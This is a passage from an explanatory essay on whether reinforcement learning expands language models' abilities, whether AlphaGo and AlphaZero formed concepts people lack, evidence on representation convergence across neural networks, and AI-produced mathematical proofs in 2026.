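Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA gave a different reply in 2025 with *ProRL* (prolonged reinforcement learning). They suspected that earlier experiments had kept to one subject and stopped before the model had begun to explore. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer and took steps to keep its answers varied. For example, training often penalises a model for drifting from a fixed reference copy of itself, but ProRL periodically replaces that copy with the current model so that it can drift further. The trained model made lasting gains on some tasks that its base model did badly on, including certain puzzles, but levelled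 off on others.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested ProRL with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per mathematics problem and 16,384 per puzzle. Four of the researchers had also worked on ProRL. The results varied by task. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL answered 96% of questions correctly in one attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a task that involves counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% in one attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model was ahead, with 40% to ProRL's 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tried. Overall, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, and failed on 175 that the base model did solve.

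Some of these gains and losses must be due to chance, because a model that succeeds once in 8,192 attempts on average will fail in all 8,192 more than a third of the time. But chance alone would not explain ProRL's lead on whole families of puzzles. Longer training seems to have expanded what the model can solve in a few areas but reduced it in more.

The losses may come from continued practice on problems the model can already solve. During training, the model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, *p* is probably near 1/8, and the chance that 256 attempts would all fail is then (7/8)^256, or about 10^-15. Further practice on that problem cannot noticeably raise pass@256, but it continues to concentrate the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*,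 observed this in a model trained on the same problems 20 times. On two hard test sets, its average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% after the fifth round, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The same training also enabled the model to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but larger losses on other problems hid the gain. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. They worked with models of about 7 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in larger ones. Still, a falling pass@k curve does not prove that a model has learned nothing new. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends measuring three effects separately: how many rare solutions a model keeps, how much more reliable its usual ones become, and how many new ones it discovers.

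### When every attempt fails

The way reinforcement learning works makes it hard for a model to discover new solutions. In the most common algorithm, GRPO, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the right one scores about +2.65 and each wrong one about −0.38. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tried four training methods on a task that the base model never solved, and the success rate stayed at zero with all four. The same methods did work on a version of the task that the base model solved about 20% of the time.

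Partial credit can get a model past this barrier. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted Manufactoria, a computer game in which players build factories that sort robots, into programming puzzles in a language no model had seen. A 4-billion-parameter model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles, so its average success rate was almost certainly below 0.03%. Ordinary training didn't improve it. Rewarding the model for the share of tests its program passed led to some progress, but the model soon stalled. Sun and colleagues then rewarded only complete solutions. The model succeeded less than 1% of the time for about 450 training steps, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

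This is the clearest case of training that enabled a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, and nobody showed the model a solution. But the tests measured whether it was getting closer to one, and few open research problems have tests like that.

The new skills also transferred only partly to other tasks. Sun and colleagues used Boden's three kinds of creativity to sort a second set of tasks, in which models had to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. Trained models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar tasks and on combinations of them, but poorly on tasks that required a qualitatively different approach. In *OMEGA* (2025), an earlier set of mathematical tests sorted the same way, accuracy on the last kind of problem stayed near zero in most settings even after training.

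A teacher can also supply correct solutions that a model fails to find itself. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models worked solutions to about 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of their ability, then trained them with ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated this three times. This raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by half a point. The method is useful, but it resembles learning something already known more than discovering something new.

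### How reliable steps extend reach

Theorists have tried to work out when training can reach solutions that the base model almost never produces. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) studied a simplified language model that writes answers of *N* words. If the base model gives the right answer with probability α, training needs a number of attempts roughly proportional to 1/α. If the base model does no better than guessing, that number can grow exponentially with *N*. With a checker that marks each word as the model writes it, the number grows only in proportion to *N*. The earlier example of an idea that takes ten right choices showed the same difference between checking the whole and checking each part.

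Few problems come with such a checker, but training can sometimes work without one if it starts with shorter problems. Suppose a solution takes 300 steps and the base model gets each one right 90% of the time. Its chance of completing the whole solution is 0.9^300, or about 1 in 50 trillion, so training on the full problem would almost never produce a success to reward. But the model gets ten steps in a row right 35% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on ten-step problems raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will complete all 300 steps about 5% of the time, and training on the full problem can begin.

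Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II*, proved a version of this for computations in which each step depends only on the current state and the next input. If a learner makes its own short problems and joins the solutions, its base model only needs to be competent at the short ones. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) adds that progress is smooth if the training problems cover a continuous range of lengths. If the range has large gaps, the model gets stuck for a long time and then improves abruptly, much as the Manufactoria model did.

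This example undermines the dispute's contrast between new abilities and greater reliability. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, and as a result it can solve a problem it would not have solved in trillions of attempts.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) proved in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* that the method works efficiently when correct intermediate steps clearly improve the chance of a correct answer, and that otherwise training may settle on an inferior way of combining the steps. Models may also need to see skills combined before they can learn to combine them further. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had seen examples of two-part problems learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts, but models that had the separate skills and had never seen them combined did not improve.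 An earlier study found that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills they already have, and the disagreement remains unresolved.

Trained models also keep their lead most often on tasks with many steps. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to look things up with a search tool. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model first has to identify the director. On 100 such questions, the trained model solved five that the base model had missed in 64 attempts, and missed one that the base model had solved. The effect is small. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, each model solved three that the other missed, so a difference of a few problems can easily be chance.

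Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* They tested models on programming, databases and other tasks that take many rounds of action and feedback. The trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew, but surprisingly, their individual actions were no better overall. In the programming task, the trained model chose the better action in 47% of situations, but in 67% of those just after a mistake, so it was mainly better at recovering.

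Zhu and colleagues also measured how likely each model was to produce the trained model's successful runs. Each action was fairly ordinary for the base model, but small differences at each step multiplied, so the trained model was about e^228, or 10^99, times as likely to produce the whole run. The base model could also succeed by other routes, so its overall chance of success was not necessarily 10^99 times lower.

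### What a finite number of tries can show

No number of failures proves that a model cannot solve a problem. After *k* failures in a row, we can say with 95% confidence only that *p*, the model's chance of success on each attempt, is below about 3/*k*. This limit is 0.3% for 1,024 attempts and about 0.02% for 16,384. A model that succeeds on average once in 100,000 attempts will usually fail all 16,384, as would a model that can never solve the problem.

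More attempts would not answer the question either. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible text of finite length a probability above zero. In principle, every base model can therefore already write every proof, and by that standard training could never give a model a new ability. Many of these experiments also excluded the least likely words at each step, which makes some answers impossible at any *k* unless that setting is changed.

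The test therefore shows only what is out of reach in practice. If *p* is 10^-12, a model that makes one attempt a minute will need about 1.9 million years on average to succeed. Training that raised *p* to 20% would cut the average to five minutes, although the base model could already succeed in principle. The base model would also need a validator good enough to pick out its one success.

The results from 2025 and 2026 agree more than the papers' titles suggest. When a base model already solves a type of problem occasionally, reinforcement learning mostly makes it more reliable and often makes it lose some rare solutions. A model can learn to solve problems it almost never solved before when a task has many steps, or when training offers partial credit or a gradual range of difficulty. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise attributes many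 of the apparent conflicts to how well the base model already suited the task. Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The systems behind the AI proofs of 2026 are far stronger, so the balance between new abilities and greater reliability may be different for them.

AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, is a useful comparison. It started from random moves and learned Go only by playing against itself. It never faced a problem on which every attempt failed, because one side wins every game and its opponent was always equally good. Hardly anyone would say that training only made AlphaGo Zero more reliable at something it could already do, although this is true by the strictest standard, since a program that plays random legal moves has a tiny chance of beating a champion.

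## Do superhuman systems form concepts that people lack?

According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, whereas AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A player rated 3,900 would be expected to win about one game in 1,600 against it, by the usual formula for turning a rating difference into a chance of winning, 1/(1 + 10^(1,285/400)). But a program might win this often just by calculating further ahead, so we can't infer from its rating whether it has ideas that people lack. To find out, we have to look at individual moves and inside the programs.

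### How AlphaGo found move 37

Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol was a *shoulder hit*, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone on the side facing the centre. Google DeepMind's web page about the program, *AlphaGo*, gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, this figure was AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a human was to make the move.

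AlphaGo could make such an estimate because it had first learned to imitate people. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, describe the version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The version that played Lee had a similar design, with three main parts:

- A *policy network* learned from 30 million positions in human games to predict an expert's next move, and was right 57% of the time. It gives every legal move a probability, *P*.
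- A *value network* learned from games of self-play to estimate who will win from a given position.
- A much faster and cruder move predictor plays a position out to the end, which gives another estimate of who will win.

To choose a move, AlphaGo simulates many continuations. At each step it follows the move with the highest *Q* + *u*, where *Q* is the average estimate for the positions the move has led to so far. The bonus *u* is proportional to *P*/(1 + *N*), where *N* is the number of times the search has tried the move. AlphaGo then plays the move it has tried most often.

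Suppose the policy network gives one move a probability of 40% and another 0.01%. If both moves look equally good, the search will try the likely one about 4,000 times before it tries the unlikely one, because the likely move's bonus takes that many tries to fall to the unlikely move's level (0.4/4,000 = 0.0001). If the unlikely move then leads to better positions, its *Q* will be higher and the search will keep returning to it. In *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, Bailey infers that move 37 must have had a very high *Q* to make up for its low *P*.

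AlphaGo's generator largely imitated human players and rated move 37 as very improbable, but the move was still chosen in validation. A Go player quoted by Google Arts & Culture credits the move to a program "unencumbered by the tradition, theory, and teaching of human play", but this describes AlphaGo Zero better. Silver and colleagues found that the network that imitated people worked better in AlphaGo's search than a stronger network trained by self-play. They presume this is because people consider a more varied set of promising moves.

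The odds are also less remarkable than they sound. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves. If 200 of them each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, a human will play one of the 200 about 2% of the time, or three times in a game of 150 moves. Almost all of these moves would be mistakes, and the hard part is recognising the rare good one. Lee did this in the fourth game with move 78, which helped him win and which Google DeepMind gives the same odds.

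KataGo, a later program, would also have played Move 37, after first exchanging another pair of moves, according to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). People could have found the move in principle, and perhaps in practice. But people can admire a single move without learning an idea they could use in other positions.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such ideas in chess and teach them. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can learn and use to solve a task. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction among the network's *activations*, the numbers that it computes on the way from a position to a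 move. Their method had four steps:

1. They took two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, and collected positions in which the two preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late.
2. In each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines that it rejected. They looked for a set of weights *v*, most of them zero, such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at every step, where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the activations on the chosen and rejected lines.
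3. They took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that seldom found the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.
4. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They kept a concept only if they could rebuild it more accurately from the activations in AlphaZero's games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

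The expression *v* · *z* means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. For example, with three activations, (3, 1, 2) on the chosen line and (1, 1, 4) on the rejected one, the weights (1, 0, 0) would work because they give 3 for the chosen line and 1 for the rejected one. The layer the researchers mainly used has 16,384 activations. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

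In that layer, AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and the human games 7,857. This 5% difference suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. But the comparison covers only games, and grandmasters may know ideas that they rarely play. AlphaZero's network may also be unable to represent some ideas that only people have.

Four grandmasters then took part. An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), names them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines in the same positions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or explained the moves in words. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move.

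| Grandmaster | Right before studying | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the four went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of about the same number. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero put the bishop on g5 first. If Black attacks it by moving a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3, but the pawn move has weakened the black king's position. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would lose if the pawn had not moved. Chess players already know how to provoke weaknesses and sacrifice pieces, but the combination was new to this grandmaster, who called the bishop move "clever". In Boden's terms, the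 idea looks more like combination than transformation. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

Teaching did not always work. Another concept involved giving up material to gain space on the board. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one such position before the lesson, but rejected AlphaZero's move in a new position afterwards. Schut and colleagues suggest that people give more weight than AlphaZero does to material and the king's safety, and that they may need more examples to learn this concept.

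The improvement is probably more than luck, but it is less certain than the article suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. With eight gains and two losses among 13 concepts, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.3. The study also had no control group. When the researchers trained the weaker version of AlphaZero, they checked that random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less than positions chosen for the concept. They did not run this check with the grandmasters, who may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think that players at this level look for such moves anyway.

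If the gains are real, people can understand some of the ideas that AlphaZero uses and human players do not. The share is harder to estimate, because the researchers kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn from examples, which probably favours ideas that people can learn too. The candidates they discarded were not necessarily too hard for people, since many may have been familiar already or useful in only one position. The pupils were also among the best players in the world, so a club player might learn much less.

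### How professional Go changed after AlphaGo

In 2017 Ke Jie, then the world's top Go player, lost 3–0 to a later version of AlphaGo. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that he said afterwards that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Professionals soon had similar programs to study with, which allows a much larger test than the one with four grandmasters.

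*Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. It used the Go program KataGo to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move and after the move KataGo would have played. A move's quality score is 100 minus the difference between these two chances in percentage points. For example, a move scores 97 if it gives a 52% chance of winning and KataGo's move gives 55%.

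Quality changed little for 66 years and then rose clearly after 2016. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. To measure this, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Before the programs appeared, this new move scored on average 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the difference shrank to 0.09.

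The study's title attributes the improvement to novelty, but the figures don't clearly show this. New moves were still slightly worse than others, so playing them earlier would not by itself make anyone stronger. Players may instead have learned from the programs which departures from tradition work. Shin and colleagues leave the cause open.

They present better evidence that players did more than memorise. About 40% of human moves matched KataGo's choice, and the quality of the other 60% rose too. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, although 99% of games have reached a new sequence by move 21. Players even responded better when their opponents had just left the program's recommended line. Players therefore seem to have learned something they could apply in unfamiliar positions. One weakness is that they measure move quality with KataGo, so any mistakes players picked up from it or similar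 programs would count as improvements.

The review *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment supporting the claim that the programs caused the improvement. Korean players who had no access to the programs during military service did not improve significantly, while their peers did. The review also cites a study in which move quality rose by two percentage points in less than two years and then levelled off.

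The levelling off is hard to interpret. People may have learned all the ideas they could. But the programs also calculate far more than people can, and some of their remaining lead must come from that. Even before the programs existed, human play was slowly moving in their direction. Across 300 years of games, human moves increasingly matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*. This suggests that people might have found some of the programs' ideas on their own after a few more centuries.

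### Why different minds might form the same concepts

AlphaZero also formed many concepts that people do have. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath et al., 2022) reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted from the network's activations, although its training did not reward it for playing like a person.

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* would explain this. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, proposed in the early 2020s that the world itself largely determines which concepts are useful, so that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same ones. A litre of gas contains more than 10^22 molecules, but they collide so often that almost all the details of their movements are soon lost. For predicting what the gas will do to a thermometer across the room, only a few quantities such as temperature matter. In general, let *X* be the details of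 a system, *Y* something far away from it and *S* a short summary of *X*. The summary is a natural abstraction if

P(*Y* | *X*, *S*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

so that anyone who knows *S* gains nothing for predicting *Y* by also learning the details. A machine that needed to predict the thermometer would therefore have good reason to form the concept of temperature.

The hypothesis is more plausible for a concept like "tree", which depends mostly on trees, than for one like "insult", which depends on how people think about one another. A machine that never dealt with people would have little use for the concept of an insult. The hypothesis is also more about the concepts we already have than about those we lack. A stronger reasoner might share all our natural abstractions and have others for effects we never notice, and some of these abstractions might involve more interacting parts than a person can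 hold in working memory. AlphaZero seems to fit this description, since it has many of our chess concepts and some others.

### Whether neural networks are converging

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a related idea, the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as neural networks become more capable, they represent the world in more similar ways, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's image of prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. A photograph of a ball and a sentence about it would be two shadows of the same ball, and better models would come closer to representing the ball itself.

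Researchers cannot compare two models' activations number by number, because the models may have different numbers of activations and arrange them differently. They usually compare how the models relate the same set of items to one another:

- *Mutual k-nearest neighbours* is the average share of an item's *k* closest neighbours that the two models have in common. If the three items closest to a dog are a wolf, a fox and a cat in one model, and a wolf, a cat and a horse in the other, the overlap is two out of three.
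- *Centred kernel alignment* compares complete tables of similarities between all pairs of items. After centring the two tables, researchers multiply matching entries, add up the products and divide by the sizes of the tables, much as in calculating a correlation.
- *Model stitching* connects the early layers of one model to the later layers of another, usually through a small adapter, and tests whether the combination still works. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls it a rigorous test of whether two representations are interchangeable.

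Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because they have more layers to compare. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the larger models are more likely to have a good match by chance. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that they no longer matched between the two models, and measured how high the scores were by chance.

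After this correction, most of the convergence in global measures disappeared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) lists centred kernel alignment among the measures that lost most of their upward trend, while measures based on neighbours kept theirs. Models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on how close. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge only on these local relationships.

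Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself may have removed the global trend because of how it treats the best match over many layers. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. They also point out that the original hypothesis claimed a very strong kind of agreement based on evidence of a weak kind, the overlap between neighbours.

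It is also unclear what the models would be converging on. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence of convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what models converge on. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models, and suggests the more modest reading that they converge on a statistical model of whatever produced their data. For text and photographs, that includes the people who wrote the text and took the photographs. These models may agree partly because they all learned our concepts from us. AlphaZero is better evidence because it learned without human games, but it is evidence only about chess.

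Even complete agreement on neighbours would not rule out concepts that people lack, because the scores are averages over chosen items, often pictures that people have already described. If a model represented all of these items as people do but also had 5% more directions, for things that nobody has described, its score might hardly change.

### The forecast that concepts will become stranger

Convergence may also stop at some point. Chris Olah, a pioneer of *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside neural networks, has a forecast associated with his name about how understandable networks will be as they get stronger. Evan Hubinger, who posts as evhub, described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019) after long exchanges with Olah, but cautioned that the post was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. The forecast is roughly this:

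1. Very simple models are easy to understand.
2. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand, because they are not yet capable of forming clear concepts and have confused ones instead.
3. Around human level, their concepts become clear and similar to ours.
4. Beyond human level, their concepts become increasingly alien.

If this is right, researchers could be misled by their own success, since their methods would work best just before they began to fail.

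The research on AlphaZero gives some support to the later part of this curve. McGrath and colleagues found that many human concepts became readable from the network around the time its knowledge of openings was developing fast. Schut and colleagues then found ideas in the much stronger final program that grandmasters called "not natural". But the grandmasters could describe these ideas in ordinary chess terms and learned to use some of them within a short study, so "alien" seems too strong a word. Chess may also leave less room for alien concepts than a science whose basic objects are still unknown, because every idea in chess has to be about the same few kinds of piece on 64 squares.

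Language models are a harder case. They learned mainly from human writing, and they need human concepts to predict what people will write, however strong they become. This is a reason to expect our concepts to remain somewhere in such models, but others could still develop alongside them.

Researchers could test the forecast more directly by repeating Schut's experiment with a series of programs, from beginners to ones far above human level. If the forecast is right, people taught with the same number of examples from each program should learn best from programs of about their own strength and less well from much stronger ones. Brain recordings offer another test. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains and models approach the same representation of reality, whatever makes models converge should also make them more similar to brains. Olah's forecast implies that this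 similarity would eventually peak and then decline.

### Reading knowledge from the inside

Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic, argues that AI will go better if people can see why models choose as they do. One common method is to look for human concepts in a model's activations, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, this method could reveal much of what even a very strong system knows. For example, overseers might find where a model represents that a plan would hurt someone, and check for that representation before letting the model act.

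A search for known concepts cannot find new ones. Someone who finds hundreds of known concepts in a model may conclude that they have read most of its knowledge, even if the decisive part is in directions nobody thought to look for. Schut and colleagues complain that interpretability researchers have tried to force machines' knowledge into what people already know. Their own method avoids this by starting from the program's choices, but the directions it finds have no names.

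Naming such a direction after the nearest human concept can mislead. When Schut and colleagues compared the concept behind the bishop move with familiar ones, it was strongly linked to gaining space and to recapturing pieces. Someone who labelled it "space" would be partly right but would not expect the queen sacrifice. It is safer to test an interpretation by using it to predict what the system will do in new cases. The four grandmasters took a test of this kind, and even after studying AlphaZero's lines, they predicted its move less than half the time.

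## New ideas and new combinations in the AI proofs of 2026

If stronger reasoners have ideas of a different kind, mathematics is a good place to look for them, because mathematicians can work with any object they can define. Chess is more limited, since every idea in it is about the same few kinds of piece. AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in 2026, and their proofs show what the ideas consist of. In Boden's terms, an idea might combine familiar ideas, explore an established way of working, or change one of its rules.

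### From Erdős's list to the October release

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a public list of them. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on the list went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, some because people rediscovered old solutions. AI tools then helped settle about 100 more, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* They helped mostly by searching the literature. In many other cases language models pieced together existing theorems, and in at least two they produced an original proof with little human input.

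In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to a harder Erdős conjecture. The conjecture, from 1946, concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly 1 apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, each point away from the edge has four neighbours at that distance. With spacing 1/5 it has twelve, because 3² + 4² = 5² allows slanted connections as well as straight ones. Finer grids do better still, but the gain is very slow, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better than these grids. Nobody had thought of the counterexample's main technique in 80 years, but The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that human specialists adapted it only a week later to disprove another major conjecture.

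In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reports that nobody had made progress on the main result for any of them in at least a decade. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) counts 377 results, and *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems out of roughly 4,000 that the model attempted. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs within days and repaired 14. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and internal models of Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis itself.

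djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, measured the wave by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 fell within six months. That is more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025, so the rate was more than 68 times the earlier average. The previous record for a whole year was four.

Most of the AI results are general proofs, which have to cover every case. A fast machine might find counterexamples more easily, since it can try many objects and needs only one that breaks the rule. But among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. They also made up about a fifth of the October release, 78 out of 372.

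### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

The result that impressed mathematicians most in October concerns prime numbers. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and a formula predicts roughly how many there are below any number *x*. How much the true count can differ from the prediction depends on the zeros of the *Riemann zeta function*, the points where the function equals zero.

The zeros that matter all lie in a vertical strip of the plane, between 0 and 1 on the horizontal axis. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. The weaker *quasi-Riemann hypothesis* is that none lie to the right of some fixed vertical line left of 1. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver at the edge of the strip that narrows higher up. OpenAI's model proved in 199 pages that there are none to the right of 7/8. The zeros are symmetric about the centre line, so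 there are none to the left of 1/8 either.

This limits the error in the predicted number of primes below *x* to roughly *x*^(7/8), whereas the full Riemann hypothesis would limit it to roughly *x*^(1/2). For example, there are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80. Ignoring smaller factors, the new result limits the error to about 10^70, or one prime in 50 million, and the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10^40.

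The proof uses the *Möbius function*, which gives each positive whole number a value of +1 if it is a product of an even number of different primes, −1 if it is a product of an odd number of different primes, and 0 if some prime divides it more than once. The values for the numbers from 1 to 10 add up to −1. If the values behaved like coin flips, the first million would add up to around a thousand, the square root of a million. Showing that the sum up to *x* never grows much faster than *x*^(7/8) is equivalent to excluding zeros to the right of 7/8.

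Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, summarises how the proof controls this sum. In simplified form:

1. It multiplies the Möbius signs by *sextic residue symbols*, which record how a number relates to sixth powers when we keep only remainders after division. The original sum, in which every multiplier is 1, belongs to the resulting family of sums, so a strong enough bound on the family also limits the original.
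2. It applies Poisson summation, a standard way of turning a sum over numbers into a sum over waves. The Möbius signs then merge with the waves into *cubic Gauss sums*, which are sums of waves weighted according to cubes.
3. Cubic Gauss sums have a hidden symmetry that Tomio Kubota and Samuel Patterson worked out by the 1970s. The proof uses it to exchange the sextic family for one that involves only squares.
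4. For squares, mathematicians already knew that the terms cancel on average about as well as coin flips do.

All of these tools already existed. The unusual step was choosing sixth powers. Six is two times three, so a sextic symbol has a part that concerns squares and a part that concerns cubes, and the proof needs theorems about both. Antipov (2026) writes in *Модель OpenAI нашла лазейку в гипотезе Римана, которую математики упускали годами* that a formula from 2021 also played a key part, and that researchers had overlooked the combination the model found.

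Mathematicians had long expected that a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would need new concepts. Alexander Dunn, who with Maksym Radziwiłł had developed some of the techniques OpenAI's proof uses, told Quanta Magazine that the proof is "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The two had developed these techniques for a different problem, and in Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* Dunn calls their use in this proof unexpected. The number theorist Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, wrote that nobody had imagined proving so strong a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

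The proof combines existing ideas, which is the most ordinary of Boden's three kinds of creativity, but experts rank the result among the most important in their field. Because the formula dates from 2021, people had the complete set of tools for only five years. The proof therefore doesn't show that number theorists overlooked something for decades, and they might have found the proof themselves fairly soon.

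Once the result was public, people could vary it. *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using ℚ[i]* (2026) takes a different approach, using numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. It proves a much weaker bound of about *x*^(599/600) on the sum it studies. Its author supplied the idea, which most people would call the insight. The language model GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first proof, and the author then improved it.

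### Habits that the experts had

Other proofs succeeded by dropping a customary first step. A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if no member divides another. The primes form such a set, and so do the numbers from 51 to 100. Erdős proved in 1935 that the sum of 1/(*n* ln *n*) over all members *n* of any primitive set stays below the same fixed limit. In 1966 he, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that the sum is at most slightly above 1 if all the members are large. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related conjecture, also worked on this one for years.

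GPT-5.4 Pro proved it in 2026. Lichtman explained that everyone since 1935 had begun by translating the problem from analysis into probability, a step that seemed so natural that nobody questioned it. The model kept to analysis and used the *von Mangoldt function*, which equals ln *p* for any power of a prime *p* and 0 for every other number. Its values at the divisors of *n* add up to ln *n*. For 12, the divisors 2, 4 and 3 contribute ln 2 + ln 2 + ln 3 = ln 12.

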